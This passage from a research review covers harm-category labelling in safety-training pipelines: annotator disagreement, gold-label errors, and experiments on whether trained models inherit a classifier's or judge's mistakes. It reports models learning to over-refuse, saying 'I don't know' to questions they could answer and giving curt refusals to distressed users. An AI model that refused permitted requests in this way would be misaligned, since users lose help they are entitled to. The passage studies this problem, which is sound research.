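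Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most of the human annotators disagreed with most of the models. One recurring mistake was that annotators treated the categories as mutually exclusive. For example, an annotator would label a conversation as financial harm but not as non-violent crime, although both could apply. Some of the disagreement in the table therefore comes from annotators stopping at one category, not from different views of the conversation.

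Agreement figures also depend on the length of the category list. In an example from *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), three annotators had 31 types of bias to choose from and never used 20 of them. Counting each unused type as agreement that it doesn't apply makes raw agreement look much higher. Removing the unused types changes what the statistic measures and can hide that the list was too long. Scores for a policy with eight categories are therefore hard to compare with those for one with 31.

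### How annotators differ

In PluriHarms, annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. Annotators who used social media often or had more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones.

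The effects of annotators' backgrounds were small on average but varied with the subject. For example, race, sexual orientation and politics slightly changed how much weight annotators gave to harm to children. The study can't show whether background also affects the choice of category, because it measured only the degree of harm.

Some annotators have a lower threshold for calling something harmful. In DisaBench, the four annotators' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. The two people who judged 1,050 exchanges differed in a similar way: in 68 of their 78 disagreements, only the first person flagged the exchange. Clearer instructions might reduce these differences. Without such instructions, whether a borderline request gets a harm category depends partly on who labels it.

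Language models used as annotators also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the models it tested gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of BeaverTails examples, even when both models came from the same family. The paper extrapolates from the models' disagreements, rather than measuring people's, and estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset.

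### Which categories occur together

BeaverTails has 14 categories and allows several per item. The labels for hate speech and for discrimination have a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always occur together. If each label applied to 10% of items, an item with one label would have about a 47% chance of having the other.

Ji and colleagues also found a notable correlation between violence and "non-violent unethical behavior". The two can overlap because the violence category includes incitement and helping with crimes that don't require force. A router that relied on the category names would wrongly treat them as mutually exclusive.

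*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset with at least three annotations per item and about 74% agreement. Each item can have several labels. For example, a request for how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught is labelled both "illegal weapons" and "criminal planning". But annotators were instructed to choose the minimum set of categories and avoid overlap where possible, so the dataset may understate how often harms occur together.

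Later steps can remove more of this information. To count examples by category, Ghosh and colleagues gave each unsafe item a primary category, the one that most annotators chose, and broke ties at random. If a developer tested a router against those labels, some of its answers would be marked right or wrong by chance.

Ghosh and colleagues scored their own classifier more leniently. They grouped overlapping categories into themes and accepted any answer in the same theme as the gold label. If the gold label was "violence", for example, "criminal planning" and "illegal weapons" also counted as correct. This avoids penalising reasonable alternatives, but the classifier's accuracy of up to 94% isn't comparable with a score that requires an exact match.

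Annotators could also describe a harm in their own words if it fitted none of the categories. The team turned these descriptions into nine more categories, including fraud and malware, whereas STAR-1 discarded its "Other" group.

Combining datasets creates further inconsistencies. Abdelnasser and colleagues translated several datasets' categories into a single list. Two of the datasets have a category for causing material harm by spreading misinformation. The team mapped one of these categories to "specialized advice" and the other to a general group for other harms. Each choice may suit its own dataset's examples, but a router trained on one mapping would appear to make errors when evaluated with the other.

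### Categories that neither models nor people could separate

A 2026 study of AI security incidents shows how categories can overlap so much that no labeller can separate them reliably. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a list of risks ranked by experts with 6,639 reported incidents. (OWASP is an organisation known for its lists of software security risks.) Three language models sorted the incidents into 20 categories. Three of these categories proved especially hard to tell apart:

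- misinformation, where the output is false or misleading
- weaponised abuse, where someone uses AI to attack others
- cross-modal safety bypass, where the attack uses images, video or audio

A deepfake video that spreads political lies belongs to three categories at once, because one describes what the AI produced, another why someone used it, and the third which medium they used. More precise definitions wouldn't make the categories mutually exclusive. Fewer than half of the incidents labelled as cross-modal bypass belonged in that category, and Lambros and Wilson attribute the confusion to the categories rather than to the classifier.

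The study labels incidents rather than requests, so its error rates don't apply to training data. A news story about a deepfake describes harm that has already happened, while a router often has to classify a request by what the user is likely to do next. But the categories in a content policy can overlap in a similar way. If a policy lists both "misinformation" and "fraud", a request for a fake investment advert fits both.

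The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about models. One reviewer decided the gold labels for all 1,200 incidents in the test set, so there is no measure of agreement between people. The reviewer first labelled each incident without seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer overruled the consensus on only 553 incidents (46%), and so must have switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases. The reviewer may have noticed details missed the first time, or simply been swayed by the votes.

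### When the gold label looks wrong

Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed the errors of GLiGuard, a small classifier, and found benchmark gold labels that are hard to defend. The request "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" was labelled safe, while a request for the driver's licence number of Frodo Baggins, a character from *The Lord of the Rings*, was labelled unsafe. GLiGuard was marked wrong on both, though its answers seem more sensible than the gold labels.

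Other disputed labels have better explanations. For example, annotators labelled "Are you doing well today?" unsafe because they had read the whole conversation it came from. The label may have been right for that conversation, but nobody could infer it from the question alone.

Zaratiana and colleagues examined unsafe texts from OpenAI's moderation set that GLiGuard had missed, and all the ones they examined were personal accounts of injury or self-harm. They consider "safe" a defensible label for these texts because the writers aren't asking for harmful instructions. That seems reasonable for a guard model that decides what to block. But a router in a training pipeline also determines whether the model learns to respond with support, which someone describing past self-harm may need.

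These disputes concern whether a text is safe, not which category it belongs to. The evidence for them is the team's own reading of its classifier's errors, without a count or an independent reviewer. The examples show that some gold labels are wrong, but not how many.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

Berlin and Swanda make a strong case for the view that disagreement is noise that clearer definitions can remove. They tested two leading models on real ChatGPT conversations, first with a one-paragraph definition of harassment and then with a definition more than 300 lines long. With the longer definition, the models disagreed about whether the user intended harassment in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, down from 24. A developer training a model needs one standard, and it seems better to set it openly than to leave it to each annotator's instincts.

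Models with similar training can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that a label is accurate. Even with the long definitions, leading models disagreed 191 times across the three categories. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements and found that most of the cases were ambiguous. Each model cited a different rule from the same document, and a person could choose between the rules only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. A longer document could set a default level of suspicion, but labellers still wouldn't know who the user was.

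The other view is that disagreement between annotators is information, which a single label discards. If two out of five annotators think a request is about self-harm, a majority vote labels it "not self-harm", the same as a request that no annotator was worried about. Keeping the votes would let the developer set a lower cut-off, so that the model offers support even when self-harm is less likely than not. Aegis 2.0 preserves some of this uncertainty with a "needs caution" label, which was the majority choice for 3,840 of 29,048 items.

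A vote of two in five isn't a 40% probability, which weakens this argument. The two annotators might have a lower threshold or have misread the instructions, as some of Berlin and Swanda's annotators did. The model also has to give one response, however many opinions the dataset preserves.

Each view seems right about a different kind of difficult request. If two categories overlap because nobody has decided where the boundary lies, the developer should decide and relabel the examples. If the intent is unclear, the annotators' conflicting labels are worth keeping, preferably with their reasons. If a request contains two harms, the annotators who chose different labels may all have been right, and the training data needs both labels.

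### What this means for reported error rates

Reported error rates are calculated as if each request had one correct label, which can make them too high or too low. In *Paved with True Intents*, new annotators changed the safe/unsafe label on 27.5% of requests. A classifier that matched the new labels perfectly would have scored 72.5% against the old ones. The rate of changed labels is probably much lower for ordinary requests, because the study selected cases where a guard model had disagreed with the original label.

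Measured cross-category error rates are probably too high where the policy's categories overlap. The GSPR model put at least 113 harmful requests from HEx-PHI in the wrong category, but some of its choices may have been reasonable alternatives. Error rates can also be too low, because truncation by the router isn't counted as an error when the annotators truncated in the same way.

Accepting any label that careful annotators can defend would avoid penalising reasonable alternatives, but a test for category-based training should still penalise a label that leads to the wrong response. For example, it should penalise labelling a self-harm request as illegal drugs, even if half the annotators did the same. When a request needs two sets of rules, a fair test would give full marks only to a router that returned both labels.

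## Experiments on whether trained models inherit the classifier's errors

Even a fair measurement of the classifier's error rate does not show how the wrong labels affect the trained model. Researchers could test this by adding known errors to the labels.

### The direct test

The experimenter would start with requests whose categories careful people agree on, and pick one recognisable kind, such as self-harm requests that use slang like "unalive". They would change the label on those requests to "illicit" and run the rest of the pipeline as usual, so that the generating model gets the wrong specification and the filter scores answers by it. The trained model would then answer new self-harm requests, some in slang and some in plain English. People who hadn't seen the labels would judge the replies by the self-harm rules.

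The experiment needs three other models for comparison: one trained on the correct labels, one trained on the same number of wrong labels scattered across the self-harm category, and the original model before any safety training. If only the model trained on relabelled slang gives curt replies to slang, it has inherited the classifier's errors on slang. If the original model was just as curt, the wrong labels may not be the cause.

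No published experiment appears to have tested whether trained language models inherit a classifier's errors in assigning harm categories. The studies below corrupt other kinds of labels or rewards, or train other kinds of models, so they are indirect evidence.

### Twelve verdicts about capital cities

In the nearest equivalent experiment, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used reinforcement learning to teach two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short trivia questions or say "I don't know". The models received a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know". In many runs, another language model graded each answer without seeing the correct one.

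One strict judge tended to reject answers about former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama responded "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals.

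To check whether so few verdicts could be the cause, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections, changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers, and retrained the models.

| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | New former-state capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

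With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as a true answer key would, the same change from no rejections to twelve raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

In the middle row, the grader accepted eight of the twelve correct answers, which seems to conflict with the theory that a correct majority is enough. Llama's accuracy may explain this. It got only 12 of the 17 questions right, and if the grader also rejected the other five answers, the average reward for answering a question about a former state was 8/17, or 0.47, slightly less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". A minority of wrong verdicts can change which response gets the higher reward when the reward for the safe alternative is almost as high. Refusal could be such an alternative in safety training.

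The differences between topics were also larger in the trained models than in their judges. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama model trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. So a router that mislabels slang requests only somewhat more often than plain ones might still produce a model that treats the two quite differently.

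By contrast, errors without a pattern did not carry over to new questions in one experiment. Yue and Vance built a grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it rewarded 83–85% of the trained models' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% on new questions, which is what chance would give. The models had memorised particular wrong answers. Scattered errors did cause harm on another set of questions, where the answer key wrongly rejected more than a third of the correct answers, across all kinds of question. Llama then refused 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs produced a model that said "I don't know" to everything. By analogy, scattered false alarms in safety training might teach models to over-refuse in general.

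The overall refusal rates did not reveal that the models had stopped answering most questions about the capitals of former states. Per 100 new questions, models trained by strict judges refused 25.5 that they had known how to answer, and models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6. Using a panel of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. Their majority vote rejected at least ten of the twelve answers, and the trained models refused at least 85% of the questions about former-state capitals that they had known how to answer.

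The models could still name these capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly answered about 95% of the questions it had refused. A model that has learned to be curt with some users might likewise still be able to write the supportive reply.

"What is the capital of X?" is an unusually easy pattern to learn, and 142 of the training questions used that exact wording, whereas people describe self-harm in far more varied language. Yue and Vance also tried a refusal task, but the judges' rejections there weren't concentrated in particular categories, so it didn't show whether such a blind spot would carry over.

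### Faulty labels and judges in safety training

The method in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) is closer to category-based training. A language model assigns each request one of ten topics and answers yes-or-no questions about the request and the response, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions. Eight fixed rules turn these answers into a verdict on each response. Training then makes the response with the better verdict more likely than the other response in the pair.

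Because the rules are explicit, one can work out which topic errors would matter. If a user asks for the steps to do something dangerous, a refusal counts as justified under any sensitive topic and ranks above an answer. If the labeller chooses "benign", the answer ranks above the refusal. Mistaking one sensitive topic for another usually changes nothing, but self-harm has its own rule. When someone expresses a wish to die without asking for a method, a refusal that offers crisis resources counts as justified. If the labeller classifies the same message as violence, no rule covers that refusal, and every pair that contains it drops out of training. This removes an example of the right reply without teaching the model a wrong one.

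Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on the same 465 pairs of responses with two different sets of labels. For the older set, the labeller interpreted the request again for each response, so it could read the same request differently within a pair. For the newer set, it interpreted each request only once. Averaged over five training runs, the model trained on the newer labels refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, about 3 percentage points less than with the older labels. There was no detectable difference in how often the model refused toxic requests.

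That is evidence that relabelling requests changes what a model does, even with a few hundred examples, but not that the model copied particular mistakes. The relabelling could change several attributes at once, and Lyu and Rahmani did not corrupt the labels for a chosen topic. In a separate check on 200 requests that people had also labelled, the labeller failed to give a valid output for eight, all of them harmful self-harm requests. Such failures produce no training pairs, so they may leave a blind spot.

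Errors in judging responses have had milder effects in safety training than in the trivia experiment. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained two chat models with a reward set by Jev, a commercial classifier that estimated the probability that a response was harmful. Before training, Lee and colleagues compared Jev with human labels on a public test set. Jev confidently rated 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe, and never confidently rated a harmless one as harmful.

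In the main Llama run, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful requests, as measured with a separate guard model. Models could in principle have learned to produce more of the harm that Jev missed, but the amount fell in all eleven runs of this type, significantly in seven. In most of these runs, harm that Jev could detect fell faster, so the harm it missed made up a growing share of what remained. The improvement on harm Jev could detect seems to have partly carried over to harm it missed.

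When Lee and colleagues used a reward of 1 or 0 instead of the probability, overlooked harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs. On medical and mental-health requests it rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points, although measurements with a second guard model showed no significant change there. Most category-based pipelines treat a label as certain, which is closer to the 1-or-0 reward than to the probability. They resemble it only loosely, because Jev scored responses and did not choose which rules applied.

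Human annotators also found much less harm in the blind spot than the guard model did. In two other Llama runs, the final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of the responses that the guard model had flagged and Jev had confidently passed. The two annotators agreed poorly (kappa = 0.21), so some apparent inherited errors may be cases where people disagree about what counts as harmful.

### What small classifiers learned from a larger one

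*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build safety classifiers that run on ordinary computers. Llama Guard 3 8B labeled about 97,000 requests as safe or as belonging to one of seven harm categories. Six small models, the students, then learned to reproduce its labels, a process called distillation. The test used 6,361 other requests, with labels derived from public benchmarks and not from Llama Guard.

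The clearest inherited error was leaving out categories when a request fit more than one. Llama Guard almost always gave a single category, and only 13 of the 25,997 harmful requests in the main part of the training data had two. One student, based on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes its verdict as text and never gave two categories on the test. Students that calculate a separate score for each category gave two or three on 4.5% to 8.2% of the requests they flagged, because several scores can pass the threshold at once.

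The model's design therefore affected whether the habit carried over. A chat model that names a category in its written reasoning is more like the Qwen student. But the other students' extra labels were not necessarily right. No test request had more than one correct category, so a student couldn't earn credit for recognising two harms.

The Qwen student also flagged fewer harmless requests than its teacher, 23 of 600 (3.8%) compared with 29 (4.8%). A difference of six requests is well within the range of chance, so it isn't good evidence that the student corrected its teacher's errors. The student also flagged slightly fewer harmful requests, 70.8% compared with 73.6%, so it may just have been less likely to flag requests of any kind. The other five students flagged between 10% and 25% of the harmless requests.

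The scores by category show more clearly what the students learned. The table gives F1 on 1,176 of the test requests. The second column shows scores for a smaller version of Llama Guard, which supplied only about 140 of the training labels.

| Category | Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | Llama Guard 3 1B | Qwen student (0.5B) | DistilBERT student (66M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
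| Hate and defamation | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Sexual content | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Self-harm | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Sensitive information | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Harmful advice | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Illicit acts | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The bottom three rows are weak evidence that the students inherited their teacher's weaknesses. The smaller Llama Guard wasn't trained on the larger one's labels and did just as badly there, so these categories may be hard for any model. The top two rows are better evidence of inheritance. The teacher was much stronger on physical harm than on hate, and so were both students, while the smaller Llama Guard scored about the same on the two. A proper control would have included students trained on the smaller model's labels.

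The study also came close to running the direct test. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues knew of two kinds of error in the teacher's labels. The teacher often failed to flag personal information in a synthetic dataset made up entirely of such information, and it labelled some requests safe in two collections that contain only harmful ones. The researchers added the missing category to 1,711 requests in the synthetic dataset. In the other two collections, they relabelled about 150 requests and dropped 90.

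They then trained one of the smallest students with and without these corrections. Putting the teacher's errors back raised macro-F1 from 0.42 to 0.44 on the main test and lowered it from 0.53 to 0.52 on a harder one. Both changes were within the noise of a single training run. The corrections changed at most 2.6% of the training data, so the average would barely move whether or not the student had inherited the errors. A score for personal information alone would have been more informative, but the comparison gives a separate score only for self-harm. Removing the extra training weight on rare categories had a much larger effect on self-harm, lowering its F1 from 0.57 to 0.20, so a model can do badly on this category even when most of its labels are right.

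All the student models are classifiers, so they output only labels. The experiments can show that labelling patterns pass from one model to another, but not whether a chat model trained under the wrong rules would give the wrong reply.

### A checker's blind spot reaches an image generator

The most controlled evidence on concentrated errors comes from image generation. In *What to Practice and What to Trust*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the STAR-1 group) trained a student model on pictures made by a teacher model. An automatic checker kept only pictures that seemed to match their captions, much as a filter in a safety pipeline keeps only answers that seem to follow the rules.

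The checker drew a box around each object and compared the boxes' positions. For a caption such as "a cup on top of a book", it accepted any picture with the cup higher than the book, even if the cup was floating. The teacher had been trained by reinforcement learning against a similar rule and often drew floating objects, which the checker failed to catch. On 200 test captions that required objects to touch, the teacher scored 77.3%, compared with 94.0% for the model it was built from.

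To separate the effects of the pictures and the checker, Wang, Liu and colleagues tested every combination of two picture sources and two checkers. The pictures for 119 "on top of" captions came from either the teacher or the original model. They were filtered by either the box checker or a split verifier, which used a detector to confirm that both objects were present and a separate vision-language model to confirm that they touched. The split verifier raised the student's contact score from 84.2% to 89.9% when the pictures came from the teacher, but made almost no difference when they came from the original model. The box checker did damage only when the pictures often contained the fault it couldn't detect.

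In another experiment, Wang, Liu and colleagues varied the number of errors. They started with the pictures that the split verifier had approved and replaced some with floating ones that the box checker had accepted.

| Share of "on top of" pictures replaced | Student's contact score |
|---|---|
| None | 89.9% |
| 28% | 84.1% |
| 55% | 81.8% |
| 82% | 76.1% |

The largest replacement affected only 9.8% of all training pictures, but the contact score fell by 13.8 percentage points. The score on a general test of counting and positioning changed by no more than one point.

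The box checker did help with errors it could detect. Students trained on the teacher's unfiltered pictures scored 84.8% on the general test, about the same as the teacher. Filtering the pictures with the box checker raised this to 90.5%, so the students did better than their teacher at counting and positioning, even though they also learned from it to draw floating objects. When the teacher was Qwen-Image, which rarely drew floating objects, filtering with the box checker did not reduce contact accuracy.

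In one respect, category-based training is more exposed than this image pipeline, because a wrong category label gives the generating model and the grader the same wrong rules by design, whereas the image teacher and checker just happened to have the same fault. The student image model drew contact correctly 94% of the time before training reduced its accuracy. Training on a concentrated set of curt examples may likewise make a language model lose the kindness towards distressed users that it learned in pretraining.

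The comparison has other weaknesses. A curt refusal is harder to recognize as an error than a floating cup, because it may be the correct reply to a different request. A language model given the wrong rules may also detect the mismatch and write an answer that the filter discards. The image study used three training runs per condition in these experiments, relied on models to score the pictures, and traced mainly one kind of spatial error. It supports the general mechanism, but its 13.8 points can't be converted into an expected loss for a safety category.

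### Errors left over from the base model

A trained model's bad answers don't all come from its training labels. Pathmanathan and Huang examined this in their 42 pairings of teacher and student models, all based on the same GPT-4o category labels.

Even with the same category labels, a larger, safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Weak teachers did reduce the students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half of its score on general tests when it learned from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

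Pathmanathan and Huang then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many requests where a single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The students had learned to respond safely but did so inconsistently. To find out where the unsafe responses came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with its base model, meaning the same model before this training. For every word of a response, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next word diverged, and averaged the result:

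D = (1/L) Σ KL(student's predictions ‖ base model's predictions)

Here *L* is the length of the text in tokens, and KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Unsafe responses tended to have a lower *D*, so the student was still behaving much like its base model there. Comparing the two models' internal representations separated safe from unsafe responses more clearly than *D* did.

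They used this to choose, from the eight responses, the one whose representation was least like the base model's. On average, this cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also somewhat reduced general ability. The safety gain persisted after reinforcement learning.

This result supports the view that many unsafe answers come from base-model behavior that safety training failed to remove. It isn't proof, because a helpful answer to a dangerous request would resemble the base model's style wherever it came from. The study also never varied the category labels, and its guard model would probably have counted a curt refusal to a suicidal user as a success. A developer who finds a bad reply should test the base model before concluding that misrouting caused it.

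### When students outgrow flawed labels

There is also good evidence that a model can become better than its supervision. In the best-known experiment, which introduced the term weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023, researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4-level model using only labels from a GPT-2-level model. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, the stronger model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two, even though its training rewarded it for matching the weaker model's labels.

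If safety training worked the same way, wrong category labels might matter little. A capable model could learn the rule the router was meant to apply and ignore the router's mistakes. One reason, from the neighbour argument of Lang and colleagues, is that a model that treats paraphrases alike can't easily learn one wrong label among many right ones.

Later work has narrowed the conditions under which students inherit errors. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), theory now suggests that students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to correct those mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) says that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the others. The most accurate labeller therefore doesn't always produce the best student, and a slightly less accurate router could be the better choice if its errors form no learnable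 pattern.

A strong student could learn a rule such as "be curt when the user writes slang", because it is easy for a language model to represent. A weak labeller's random errors are harder to turn into a rule. This fits the contrast Yue and Vance found between doubts about former states and arbitrary errors on single answers.

The length of training may also matter. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzed small image-style networks mathematically and found that, when data were plentiful, a strong student corrected its teacher's labels early in training. Training for longer could then make the student worse. Whether large chat models behave the same way is uncertain, but an experiment on wrong category labels should test the model at several points during training, not only at the end.

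Most of this theory also assumes fairly clean data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that the weak teacher and the unlabelled examples often have systematic biases, such as too few examples from a minority group. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where the student is most confident. This could help if the student is unsure about the requests that the router mislabelled, but a student that has learned the router's error as a rule may be confident in its wrong answers.

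In the 2023 experiment, a strong model learned from a much weaker one, but safety training also often lacks this gap in ability. STAR-1 used GPT-4o to label requests for far smaller models, and PACT had Qwen3-8b label its own training data. A student that knows no more than its labeller is less able to correct the labeller's errors, although it may still smooth out inconsistent labels.

A trained model seems most likely to correct the classifier's errors when it is more capable than the classifier, the errors are scattered, and each mislabelled request resembles many correctly labelled ones. A keyword filter that occasionally mislabels plainly worded self-harm requests would meet these conditions, but a language model that labels every "unalive" request as illicit would not, because no self-harm request containing that word would be labelled correctly.

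## Experiments with training that depends less on the label

A developer who can't rely on the trained model to correct wrong labels could make the training depend less on those labels. Several published methods do this, although most of their developers had another aim, such as reducing over-refusal. None of them deliberately mislabelled requests to test the effect, so their experiments show how well each method works on ordinary data, and its effect on misrouting has to be inferred from its design.

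### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o3, learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show how fragile that decision can be with two prompts that ask for the same technical details for lighting a firework composition from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise. It refused the other, which opens by asking how to do it, after classifying it as a request for help with explosives. A user who was refused could have obtained the details by rewording the question.

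Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, puts the emphasis on what the answer contains. When GPT-5 received the prompt that reads like an exercise, it withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. OpenAI attributes o3's full answer to its reliance on intent: it judged the prompt benign and therefore complied. (A licensed fireworks technician might still have preferred o3's answer.)

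The method keeps the two training stages of deliberative alignment. For supervised fine-tuning, the generating model reads the category's specification and chooses one of three response modes:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance but leaves out operational detail
- a refusal with redirection, which declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives

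In reinforcement learning, two reward models each give the response a score from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

The safety score *s* measures how well the response follows the category's specification. Full compliance scores 1, a severe or definite violation scores 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. The helpfulness score *h* can be high because the response does what the user asked or because it serves the user's underlying needs, for example by explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a dangerous answer gets almost no reward however helpful it is.

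OpenAI changed its rules on illicit behaviour to match. The model previously had to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing. It now has to refuse only if its response would make wrongdoing materially easier, so it may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms.

These changes should make false alarms less damaging. Suppose a router files the baseball question about stealing a base under illicit behaviour. Under Rule Based Rewards, a label like that made refusal the ideal response. Under the new rules, a grader given the illicit-behaviour rules should still give the full answer a safety score near 1, since it helps nobody commit a crime, and a bare refusal would score lower on helpfulness. Intent still matters only when a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, in which case the new rules tell the model to decline even general information.

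Some cross-category errors should also do less damage. If a router classifies a suicidal message as illicit, the model can still earn a high *h* for supporting the user's well-being, and the definition of *h* doesn't mention the category.

The weak point is *s*, which still comes from one category's specification. In this hypothetical example, the policy puts the request about the sister in both privacy and violence, but the router returns only "violence". The scores in this table are invented.

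| Reply | *h* | *s* under both sets of rules | Reward | *s* under violence rules only | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advice and tips for finding her | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Safety advice only | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The model learns to leave out the search tips under both sets of rules, but it learns to include them under the violence rules alone, because those rules don't protect the sister's whereabouts and the tips make the reply more helpful. Truncation therefore remains a problem, as does any cross-category error that hides the rule a response would break. Misses also remain a problem, because the safety score applies only to prompts the developer has already identified as safety-related.

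To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other learned safe completions. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt. An automatic grader judged each answer safe or unsafe by the rules for the prompt's category. A classifier sorted the prompts by intent into benign, dual-use and malicious. A dual-use prompt seems legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose. The last column compares two released models, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

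| Intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Over 1 point higher on a scale of 1 to 4 | 10 points higher |

On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, the lowest score, and a reply that adds safety education scores 2. Part of the gain on malicious prompts therefore comes directly from the new style of refusal.

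The training and the safety figures both depend on the category labels, so a high score can't rule out the shared-label failure described earlier.

For 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, three to five human reviewers compared the two models' answers without seeing OpenAI's policy, so their ratings didn't rely on the category rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

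Neither test has a self-harm category. About two-thirds of the 9,000 prompts concern illicit behaviour, and the rest concern hate, erotic content or sensitive information. The likely benefit for a suicidal user whose request is mislabelled is therefore untested.

OpenAI still organises its safety testing by category. Its August 2026 model update compares several versions of its chat models on difficult prompts in each category. The comparison shows how OpenAI reports safety, but not whether it still looks up one specification for each prompt during training.

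### Giving the teacher the whole policy

Most of the pipelines described so far collect requests and then sort them. A developer can instead have a model write requests that break a given rule, so the intended category is known from the start. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) don't look up a category at all in *PolicyAlign*.

A strong language model reads the safety policy and writes varied requests that violate it. Two copies of the same chat model then respond to each request. The teacher has the entire policy in its prompt, while the student sees only the request. To choose the most useful requests, Wu and colleagues calculate

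score = (average log-probability of the student's response) − (average log-probability of the teacher's response)

Both probabilities come from the student. A high score means the student would be unlikely to write what the teacher wrote, so the policy makes a large difference. The method keeps the highest-scoring requests. The student then writes new responses to them, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's word-by-word predictions and the teacher's.

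The teacher sees every rule, so no router can leave out the relevant ones. This removes the lookup step that leads to cross-category errors and truncation in other pipelines. But the teacher still has to work out which rules apply, and the student also learns from the teacher's mistakes. The filter might favour some of those mistakes. If the student would have comforted a distressed user and the teacher wrongly gave a curt refusal, the gap between their responses would be large and the request would score highly.

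Misses can still occur in a new way, because the student is not trained on kinds of request that the generating model never writes. All the generated requests are also intended to break the policy, so the training set has no harmless examples to discourage false alarms.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with harmful answers averaged over four tests. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest requests that the model answered in full.

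| Version | Harmful answers | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% |
| Original model with the policy in its prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on policy-based examples | 8.0% | 81.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% |

The student ended up safer than the original model was when given the policy. This is possible because the teacher's parameters follow the student's during training, so the teacher improves too.

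PolicyAlign produced less over-refusal than fine-tuning on written examples, but more than the original model. The difference was larger in a test with a code of conduct for finance, where PolicyAlign answered 99.3% of harmless requests and the fine-tuned model answered 85.6%.

These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of showing the teacher the whole policy. Isolating it would take a second version of PolicyAlign, identical except that its teacher saw only one category's rules. In addition, a guard model scored the answers to harmful requests, so curt refusals would probably have counted as safe.

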